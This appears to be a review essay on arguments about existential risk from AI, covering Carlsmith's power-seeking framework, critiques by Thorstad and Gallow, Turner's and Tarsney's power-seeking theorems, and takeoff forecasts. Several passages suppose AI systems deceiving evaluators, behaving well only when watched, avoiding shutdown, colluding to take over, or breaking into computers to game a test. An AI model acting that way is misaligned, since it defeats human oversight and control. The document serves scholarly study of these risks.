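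These conversations are decent evidence about Russell's scenario, which, like the story of King Midas, requires a machine that takes a wish literally. GPT-4o did not do that. But Carlsmith is mainly worried about systems that know what their developers want and pursue something different. A deceptive system would have given Thorstad the same reassuring answer as a well-behaved one. Thorstad himself writes, shortly before describing the conversations, that a system set on disempowering humans would hardly tell us its plans.

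He also expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, but this is open to question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites an experiment on faulty rewards in which the more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. In other early tests, larger language models, and models with more training on human ratings, were more likely to flatter people and to express a desire for power or for avoiding shutdown. None of this is strong evidence about today's systems, and if we discount GPT-4o's good answers as evidence of what it would do, we should also discount other models' bad answers.

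### Carlsmith's reply

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) criticized how people argue for instrumental convergence. He wrote that general arguments for AI risk rarely look closely at the trade-offs an AI system would face in deciding whether to seek power, and he called his own report "somewhat guilty" of this.

A reader commented that Gallow, Thorstad and another critic, Matthew Barnett, had been making this point for some time, and that the report did not seem to discuss an AI's costs and benefits at all. Carlsmith rejected the second part of the complaint, citing the report's section on controlling a system's circumstances. There he imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who only wants money for himself. Bob doesn't need to share Carlsmith's goals, because Carlsmith can pay him for the work, keep him away from the company bank account, and rely on the law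 to make theft unattractive. These precautions would work less well if Bob were a much better hacker. Carlsmith also pointed to the billion-dollar cheque. The reader withdrew the criticism and apologised.

In the same reply, however, Carlsmith agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of the report, and he added a note to his post crediting Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad and others. He explained that his thesis only inferred power-seeking in *some* possible situation from misbehaviour in *some* possible situation. He still thinks that inference is reasonable, but showing that a system would seek power in the situations it actually meets requires considering its objectives, abilities and circumstances together. A later section of the report attempts this, but Carlsmith describes the result as more a catalogue of difficulties than a direct argument.

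This concedes much of what Thorstad said in 2023, but not that the risk is small, since a long list of difficulties can be a good reason to worry.

Carlsmith's replacement framework compares an AI system's best plan for taking over the world with its "best benign alternative", meaning the best thing it could do instead. Suppose the system thinks that a takeover would succeed with probability *p*. Let *T* be the value it places on having taken over, and *C* the cost it attaches to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt and *B* the value of the best benign alternative. In simplified form, a rational system attempts a takeover only if

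*p*(*T* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

Both critics' examples fit this. Gallow does not try to become a billionaire, because *p* is low and *B*, his life as it is, is quite good. Thorstad does not rob the bank, because *C* is very high. Carlsmith calls this kind of cost an "inhibition", and he too illustrates it with someone who would like a bank's money but won't steal it.

He then uses the framework to restate the classic argument for AI risk, as he finds it in the work of Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks developers will build systems that plan, carry out their plans and care about outcomes in the world, because a good AI assistant or employee would need to do these things. He is less sure that these systems will care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to use stolen computers.

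The next premise is that some of these systems could take over the world very easily, with near certainty and by many routes. If *p* is close to 1, the system can ignore the prospect of failure. If there are many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions do not cover. A system that has learned not to lie, for example, might find a way of misleading people that it does not count as lying. With *p* close to 1 and *C* close to zero, the inequality reduces to *T* > *B*, so even a slight benefit from having taken over would be enough.

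Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. The AI makes its paperclip, then takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, that a successful takeover would make it completely sure, and that a failed takeover would get the paperclip destroyed. If a paperclip is worth 1 to it and no paperclip is worth 0, then *B* is 0.999, and the attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is higher than 0.999. Even a 1% chance of failure, the figure Carlsmith uses, would be enough to deter it.

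Carlsmith also doubts that *T* > *B* is guaranteed when takeover is easy. You might be glad to be given a flourishing kingdom, but not if you had to bomb it flat first. Similarly, if you wanted to make a paperclip and spend the next week with your family, you would not leave home for a month of hacking and construction work just to be a little more certain of making the paperclip. Defenders can answer that a sufficiently powerful AI could take the kingdom undamaged and still spend the week with its family. Carlsmith notes that each answer of this kind requires a still more powerful AI.

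Barnett objects that *B* might be very high. An AI with strange goals could sell its labour, become rich within the law and buy enormous numbers of paperclips. War is wasteful, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist a takeover. On his view, trade could be the better choice even when conquest would take few resources. Another reader replied that AI systems might also disempower people without violence, for instance by spreading an ideology that leads people to submit. Barnett accepted that his argument did not address cases where people hand over power voluntarily.

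The assumption of many routes answers Thorstad only in part. It works well if an AI is restrained only by narrow prohibitions, because a clever system can look for an action they don't mention. But somebody who cares about the bank's customers doesn't look for a way to rob them that no rule forbids. Similarly, an AI that valued people's control over their own lives wouldn't want a loophole that let it take that control away. So a lot depends on whether training gives systems that sort of concern or just a set of prohibitions. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI's motives well enough.

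It is also uncertain whether takeover would ever be so easy. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have this kind of advantage if AI abilities rose extremely fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, though, because by then people would have somewhat weaker AI systems working on computer security and monitoring.

Carlsmith is more pessimistic about avoiding a less extreme situation, in which people keep their power only because they manage to restrict their AI systems or because the systems choose not to take it. If AI systems guard other AI systems, people could lose power whenever the guards join a takeover attempt or stop following instructions. He thinks the world is heading for this situation. But a takeover attempt could easily fail in such a world, so every term in the inequality matters again, and we can no longer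 predict what the systems would do from the usefulness of power alone.

### Philosophers who defend parts of the argument

Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar view by a more abstract argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which answers both Gallow and Thorstad. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he argues that this often fails to predict what an agent will do, because without knowing its goals we cannot always tell which option gives it more power. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith's restated argument relies on a very similar condition, which makes sense because an agent that can have everything has fewer trade-offs to make.

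Tarsney also requires less of the argument than Thorstad, who wants a strong case that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. As Tarsney reconstructs it, the argument is that agents tend to seek power by default and alignment is difficult, so developers should not be *extremely* confident, before they deploy a system, that they have removed the tendency. This is much easier to show, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that the risk is worth taking seriously. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove.

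Bales and colleagues similarly say that the arguments they review aim at plausibility "rather than very high probability or proof". As Thorstad points out, they define instrumental convergence as a claim about usefulness. Dung defines it the same way, as do Ngo and Bales. Bales and colleagues say only that the thesis seems to suggest that many AI systems would seek power. They also recommend that both sides spend more time on the goals that AI systems are likely to have, given how people train them. They include the critics because Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, considers agents whose desires are chosen at random. Thorstad's appeal to the moral understanding of language models is at least the type of argument they recommend.

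Bales and colleagues also discuss the idea that highly intelligent systems would outgrow bad goals. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it were intelligent enough to reflect on its goals, and that such a system would not keep just any goal it started with. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. The same answer applies to Thorstad's suggestion that a superintelligent system would have more than enough capacity for moral learning to see that disempowering humanity is wrong. A system with that capacity might still not act on what it learns.

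Some of these philosophers have contributed to both sides. Kirk-Giannini is an author of both this review and the 2023 paper that Thorstad relies on. Bales and Ngo defend a version of the argument, but Bales has separately distinguished three possible meanings of "disempowerment" and argued that it could often fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### Evidence from the behaviour of AI systems

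When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in October 2023, there were no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals. Most of the six researchers on existential risk from AI whom Hadshar interviewed considered the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. Several said they relied much more on conceptual arguments than on experiments. A gap in the conceptual argument was a serious problem at that time, because there was little other support for the claim that AI would seek power.

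The evidence for reward mis-specification was much stronger and included cases outside games. Hadshar describes a healthcare screening system from 2019 that had learned to predict the cost of patients' care. Black patients had unequal access to care, so less money was spent on treating them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. However, the system was not seeking power, and none of the known cases of mis-specification had been catastrophic. Examples of goal misgeneralization were sparse, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves.

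The lack of examples of power-seeking did little to support Thorstad's side either. Hadshar points out that AI systems might start to seek power only once they are more capable, or pursue goals more consistently, than the systems of 2023. The behavior of agents carrying out long tasks on their own is therefore better evidence than a chatbot's statements about what it would do.

Even so, a single kind of misbehaviour could support Goal Pursuit without supporting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If a group of agents broke into another company's computers during a test to find out how the examiners would score them, they would have gained access to someone else's property because it helped them with another goal. This would be much closer to the bank robbery than Thorstad's conversations with GPT-4o are, and the same agents might have condemned the break-in if asked about it beforehand. But wanting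 a better test score is a narrow, short-term aim, very far from wanting permanent control over humanity.

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith draws a related distinction between *local* and *global* vulnerability to AI systems. Under local vulnerability, a system might succeed at some kind of misbehaviour, such as manipulating its own training, without any serious risk that people would lose control altogether. Under global vulnerability, people could lose control permanently if their precautions failed. If the imagined agents had worked together, their coordination would be the most worrying part for his global scenarios, because he thinks people will probably have to rely on some AI systems to keep others in check.

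Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. If a new system broke the rules less often than an older one, Thorstad could say that the faults were ordinary ones that better training can fix. But the improved score would look the same whether the new system had better values or was better at noticing when somebody is watching.

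## Do mathematical theorems show that most goals favour power?

Carlsmith's power-seeking report cites work by Alexander Turner and colleagues as a formal version of its argument about instrumental convergence. A proof would be valuable because critics say the informal argument moves too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the claim that AI systems would seek it. Examining a proof's assumptions also takes mathematical skill more than experience of training AI systems, so philosophers who work on decision theory can join the debate on fairly equal terms with AI researchers.

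Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an earlier attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they called the existing arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical". Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise the total value it sees across all regions. According to Thorstad's summary in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the agent does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain a region whenever the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. An agent that cared nothing about the region where people live would therefore take all its resources. But a critic would dispute that an agent would be so indifferent, and the model gives no reason to expect it.

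### Counting reward functions

Turner's theorem assumes much less about what the agent wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that moves among a finite number of states, like positions in a video game. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the policy that earns the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

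They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from *s* under each, and average the results:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out what the agent gets just for being in *s*. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

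Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and that state's reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent one step away from five states, any of which it can stay in forever, will choose the one with the highest reward. The highest of five such numbers averages 5/6, so this agent's power is 5/6.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for "most" reward functions. One state has more options than another if, once we relabel the states, it offers a copy of everything the other offers and something else. "Most" means that if we shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the state with more options as will favour the other. Under certain conditions,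 moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best policy.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent will settle permanently in whichever of six end states it ranks highest, and one of the six is shutdown. Shutdown comes first in 120 of the 720 possible rankings, so if all rankings count equally, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in five cases out of six. Similarly, most reward functions would have Pac-Man avoid the nearest ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring system.

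The agent need not be averse to shutdown in particular, since each of the other five end states is also best in only one ranking out of six. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a robot in a room, which will tend not to stay idle permanently in any one chosen spot.

They also show that this isn't true by definition. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a position with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3, but the second move is twice as likely to be the best one. They warn that their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that none of this proves a superintelligent AI would seek power.

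### Avoiding shutdown and seizing control

Thorstad's first challenge is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Carlsmith's argument depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown and does not show that a system would try to take over. Thorstad thinks it would help later in the argument, as an answer to somebody who says that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to do so.

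Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would usually gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that power in their sense is just a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever they are. An agent could want such a position in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

If one of the six end states is a world under the AI's total control, it is also best in only one ranking out of six. The count would favour takeover only if control let the agent reach many end states that it could not reach otherwise. If control added 94, for example, 95 of the 100 end states would require a takeover, and one of those 95 would be best in 95% of rankings.

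This is plausible, because an agent that must leave people in charge cannot rearrange the world however it likes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make a similar count for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays, so most ways of assigning rewards to the screen reached at step 1,000 favour leaving. But the player doesn't have to harm anyone to leave the room. Counting end states also leaves out the risk of losing a fight for control and the possibility that the agent cares about what it has to do to win.

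### Dreamland

The second challenge is that redescribing shutdown could reverse the result. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave, and it does nothing there beyond activities like counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has ten end states, each a different way of counting sheep. The agent now has fifteen possible end states, these ten harmless ones and the five from before. If all rankings count equally, a harmless state is best in ten cases out of fifteen. This raises the chance that the agent effectively takes itself out of action from one in six to two in three, without making its goals any safer.

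Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers have an easy way to remove the threat. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same and would value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but defenders who choose it have to give up the method of counting states.

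The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the original result as well as Dreamland. If the agent sees no difference between the ten harmless states, they count as one, and the chance of shutdown goes back to one in six. If it also sees no difference between the five other end states, they count as one too, and the chance rises to one in two. So we cannot do the count until we know which differences the agent cares about, which is already a fact about its goals. A defender might reply that capable agents will probably care about many differences in the outside world, because people will build them to do things there. This is reasonable, but it relies on a prediction about how people will use AI and not on the theorem.

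### Shuffled values and trained values

Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, so the fact that most permutations of those values would make it behave differently doesn't tell us what it will do. He considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, 18 favour a crime. It doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky to become someone who would help, or that adding more crimes to the list would make him more dangerous.

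The permutations are relevant only if they are values that the agent could easily have ended up with, and Thorstad points out that the model includes no training and no learning of values. In the 2024 working paper, Thorstad calls a related problem "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices that developers actually make, and a theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that developers should use some judgment. Turner and colleagues had themselves noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but they did not try to prove this.

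Thorstad also objects in his working paper that the theorems portray agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This objection is less persuasive, because an optimal policy describes what an agent does, not how it thinks, and a reward function can represent sophisticated moral preferences as easily as crude ones.

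Two later papers bring the mathematics closer to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal and require only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and the settings give these outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0. Swapping death's value with that of either fruit redirects him to that fruit, so for every setting that leads to death, two lead to survival. The theorem would not apply to a procedure that chose death whatever its settings, because that procedure would not be retargetable.

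Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method can train a system for many tasks. They give the example of DQN, an older algorithm that never learned to leave the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could direct it to the treasure outside. This is a good answer to the objection that real agents are not optimal, but a weaker answer to Thorstad, because the result is still about most possible settings and developers do not choose settings at random.

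Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns some goal that fits its behaviour in training, and ask what such goals would lead it to do in new situations. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fit the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

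Krakovna and Kramar then give the agent a choice about shutdown in a situation unlike any in its training. Because the agent never visited these states, its training places no limits on how it values them. Any goal that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into one that makes the agent avoid shutdown, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state that the agent can keep returning to. The new goal fits the training just as well. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With five states this is five-sixths, as in the earlier example.

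This partly answers Thorstad's complaint, since the permutations are now goals that training has failed to rule out. The main weakness is that Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks one of these goals at random. They list this among their simplifications, along with a very patient agent, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to anything it saw in training. Their own example suggests that the random choice is unrealistic. In the new levels, the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal by carrying on with a pattern it had learned, rather than by picking a place to go at random. To predict whether a system will accept shutdown, we would need to know which patterns its training has taught it and how far they extend to new situations.

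*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes that Krakovna and Kramar have moved the idealisation instead of removing it. It also cites Turner's 2022 caution that although rewards change a neural network during training, the trained system may not try to obtain reward. *The Veto Variable* considers it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss.

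### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow instead grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires would be random, and asks what it would probably do. He gives each way the world could be a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, and that the actual number is as likely to exceed it by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. He also assumes that how much the agent likes some worlds is no evidence of how much it likes the rest.

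On these assumptions, an agent making a one-off choice between two actions is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first protects its life and the second ends it. With more than two options, some can be likelier than others. But in the kind of decision Gallow thinks real agents face, in which the outcomes include facts about how the agent acted, each of *n* options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If accepting shutdown were one of four options, the agent would have at least a one-in-eight chance of choosing it.

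Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance, if the desires follow a bell curve. An action with one certain result might be exactly what the agent wants or exactly what it doesn't, whereas an action with many possible results averages the good with the bad. The certain action is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be quite small. In one of his illustrations, the three options have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being the best. The bias also doesn't clearly favour survival or self-improvement, because an agent can't be sure what it would choose with a better mind.

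The second bias is towards keeping its present desires, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The third is towards actions that leave more choices for later, and here Gallow partly agrees with Turner. Suppose the agent in the earlier example picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. It can choose from six plans, one for each end state, and five of them begin with staying switched on. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, so the agent stays on five times out of six.

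Gallow denies that keeping choices open is the same as seeking power in any ordinary sense. He also mentions that more options take longer to consider and can provoke resentment in others. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

One critic objected online that most agents with random goals would gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what agents with random desires would do in a decision with several stages. This is a gap in his case, because a plan to take over the world would have many stages, and his firmest results are about single choices.

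### Where Tarsney supports the claim, and where the support ends

Tarsney designed his framework for choices with several stages. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random, but Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how they are generated. He requires only that the process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals in advance, and almost never produces an agent that values everything equally.

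He then defines power by the set of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He compares two positions, A and B, in four ways.

| What makes A more powerful than B | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More than half the time |
| A also allows some improvement on every lottery in B, whatever the agent wants | Almost surely |
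| A offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least half the time |
| A also allows some improvement on every lottery in that copy, whatever the agent wants | More than half the time |

The first comparison, slightly idealised, is about survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, but a living one could get the same result by doing nothing. In the six-state example, suppose the agent can either shut down now or stay on and keep all six end states available, including shutdown. It prefers to stay on in five rankings out of six. In the sixth it is indifferent and might as well toss a coin, so its overall probability of staying on is 11/12.

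Dreamland doesn't affect this result. An agent that enters Dreamland loses access to everything outside, so neither position offers everything the other does. But the third comparison allows relabelling, and by that standard ten ways of counting sheep would amount to more power than the five end states outside. The survival result also treats shutting down now and shutting down later as the same outcome. An agent that cared about obeying promptly would distinguish between them, so it would lose something by staying on.

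Tarsney's proofs therefore support, in a limited sense, the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. If one position offers everything another does and more, agents with random goals will tend to choose it. If it also allows an improvement whatever their goals are, they will almost always choose it, and will accept at least some small risk to get it. He thinks money, energy and computing power may come close to meeting this second condition, since they help with almost any goal.

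The support ends when an agent must give up some options to gain others, which he says is true of most if not all real choices. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are six outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other five equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/8, leaving the rest at 1/8 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other five will prefer the first position, because it can rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives it a 3/8 chance instead of 1/5. So we can't say which position has more power without knowing what the agent wants.

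This difficulty disappears if an agent can get *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position could serve its goals better. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, though Tarsney allows that an agent might decline it if gaining it required large sacrifices or if the agent already expected to do very well without it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

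An agent can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. He thinks agents probably have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the conditions for future work. His proofs do not show that an agent seeking power for itself would take it from people.

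The theorems also don't show that real AI systems would have random goals. Tarsney says that precise probabilities hardly matter, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. That would be true if the agent's goals were random, but he doesn't argue that they would be. He says that trained systems might have values that reliably make them uninterested in power.

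## Timelines and runaway growth: how speculative are the premises?

Tarsney's results are most useful for predicting what an agent will do when it could get near-absolute power. An AI system is most likely to be in that position if it quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else. The best-known reason to expect this is the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that self-improving AI will bring a rapid, sustained explosion in machine intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one.

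Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given strong enough reasons to believe in runaway growth. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, which many earlier sceptics denied. As late as 2022, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that machines would never match human intelligence, because the brain is a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to run on a computer. Their argument is now mostly of historical interest, and it matters little to the dispute over the reports, since Carlsmith's APS systems need only outperform people at some tasks that bring power.

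Thorstad doubts the premise of runaway growth. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Advocates usually have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, from 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

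### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict explosive growth. Their claim is unusual enough to start with a low probability, so they must do more than show that such growth is possible or that a few considerations point towards it. Rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a more recent projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

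How low the starting probability should be depends on what the claim is compared with. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so growth itself sped up. Readers raised this kind of history in the online discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. Thorstad answered that humanity had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, none of which was itself accelerating. But if growth has sped up several times before, the suggestion that it might do so again is less extraordinary. A better reason for caution, given in Davidson's growth report, is that the historical feedback loop broke in about 1880 and AI would have to restart it.

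Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, continued only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money, as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

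He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also has physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and packing more of them into a circuit makes overheating harder to prevent.

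Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can say what this would mean.

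The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on how players' strength is measured. The usual measure is Elo points, which Ord points out is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Ord doubts that there is a fact about which description is right. This is also a problem for advocates, who can hardly promise that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent if there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

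### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern will last through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems as the same thing. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have done his work.

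Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the speed of progress equals the effort going into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each further improvement takes. He supposes that AI had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean improvements were becoming easier as AI improved. Once AI systems added their own growing effort, progress would become explosive.

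Thorstad objects that the history was nothing like this. Hardware doubled regularly, but intelligence did not, and the effort was far from constant. Bostrom also lists ways AI might improve quickly, such as reading the whole Library of Congress or running on more chips. Thorstad finds several of these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would continue for long. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, which Thorstad says restates the claim without supporting it.

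These criticisms are convincing, but somebody else might have a better argument. In the discussion under Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard models of innovation produce runaway growth even when ideas get much harder to find, if AI can do most work and output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He was happy to leave the economic version to economists, who he said mostly regard it as a fringe view worth discussing. However, the foundation's reports relied on the economic version.

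### What the objections touch in the Cotra and Davidson reports

Cotra's 2020 forecast did not include self-improving AI. Davidson added it in 2023, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Somebody who rejected the singularity hypothesis could therefore accept everything Cotra wrote. Physical limits and the growing difficulty of research do bear on two of her inputs, the price of computation and the rate at which algorithms improve. The gap between hardware and intelligence is less of a problem for her, because she assumed that transformative AI would need many orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3 had used, and never that doubling computation would double intelligence.

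Davidson's 2021 growth report allows for diminishing returns, and Thorstad cites it as an example of a model that does. The bottleneck objection is more serious for the report. If some essential work is hard to automate, extra output cannot simply buy more of every kind of labour, so the feedback loop is weaker.

Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the takeoff report depends on AI capabilities rising continuously with more training computation and better algorithms. But its forecast of about three years from partial to full automation is far more modest than Bostrom's scenario of growth reaching infinity in eighteen months. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a further year, and compares takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which can be gradual and still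 terrifying. These forecasts don't require intelligence to grow a thousandfold or growth to continue indefinitely.

Thorstad welcomes attempts by Cotra, Carlsmith and others to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks doing without it makes the rest of the argument harder. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to react, and less powerful systems are less able to disempower anyone. If dangerous systems are also a long way off, safety research on today's systems may be irrelevant to them, and later generations might be better placed to do the work.

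### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fizzles

Progress need not slow down even if each improvement is harder than the last, because each improvement may also add to the workforce looking for the next one.

Suppose AI systems do all AI research, on a fixed number of chips. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Two further numbers describe the research. The first, λ, is how much extra researchers help: it is 1 if twice as many make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The second, β, is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. In a standard model of innovation that Ord sets out, the proportional growth rate of *A* is then

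*k* × *A*^(λ − β),

where *k* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as *A* rises. If β is larger, growth slows down. Takeoff researchers often write the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Roughly speaking, *r* is how many times the software doubles when research effort doubles once.

As an illustration, let λ be 1 and suppose that the first doubling takes a year.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | *r* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
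|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much | 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| Twice as much | 1 | The same | 10 years |
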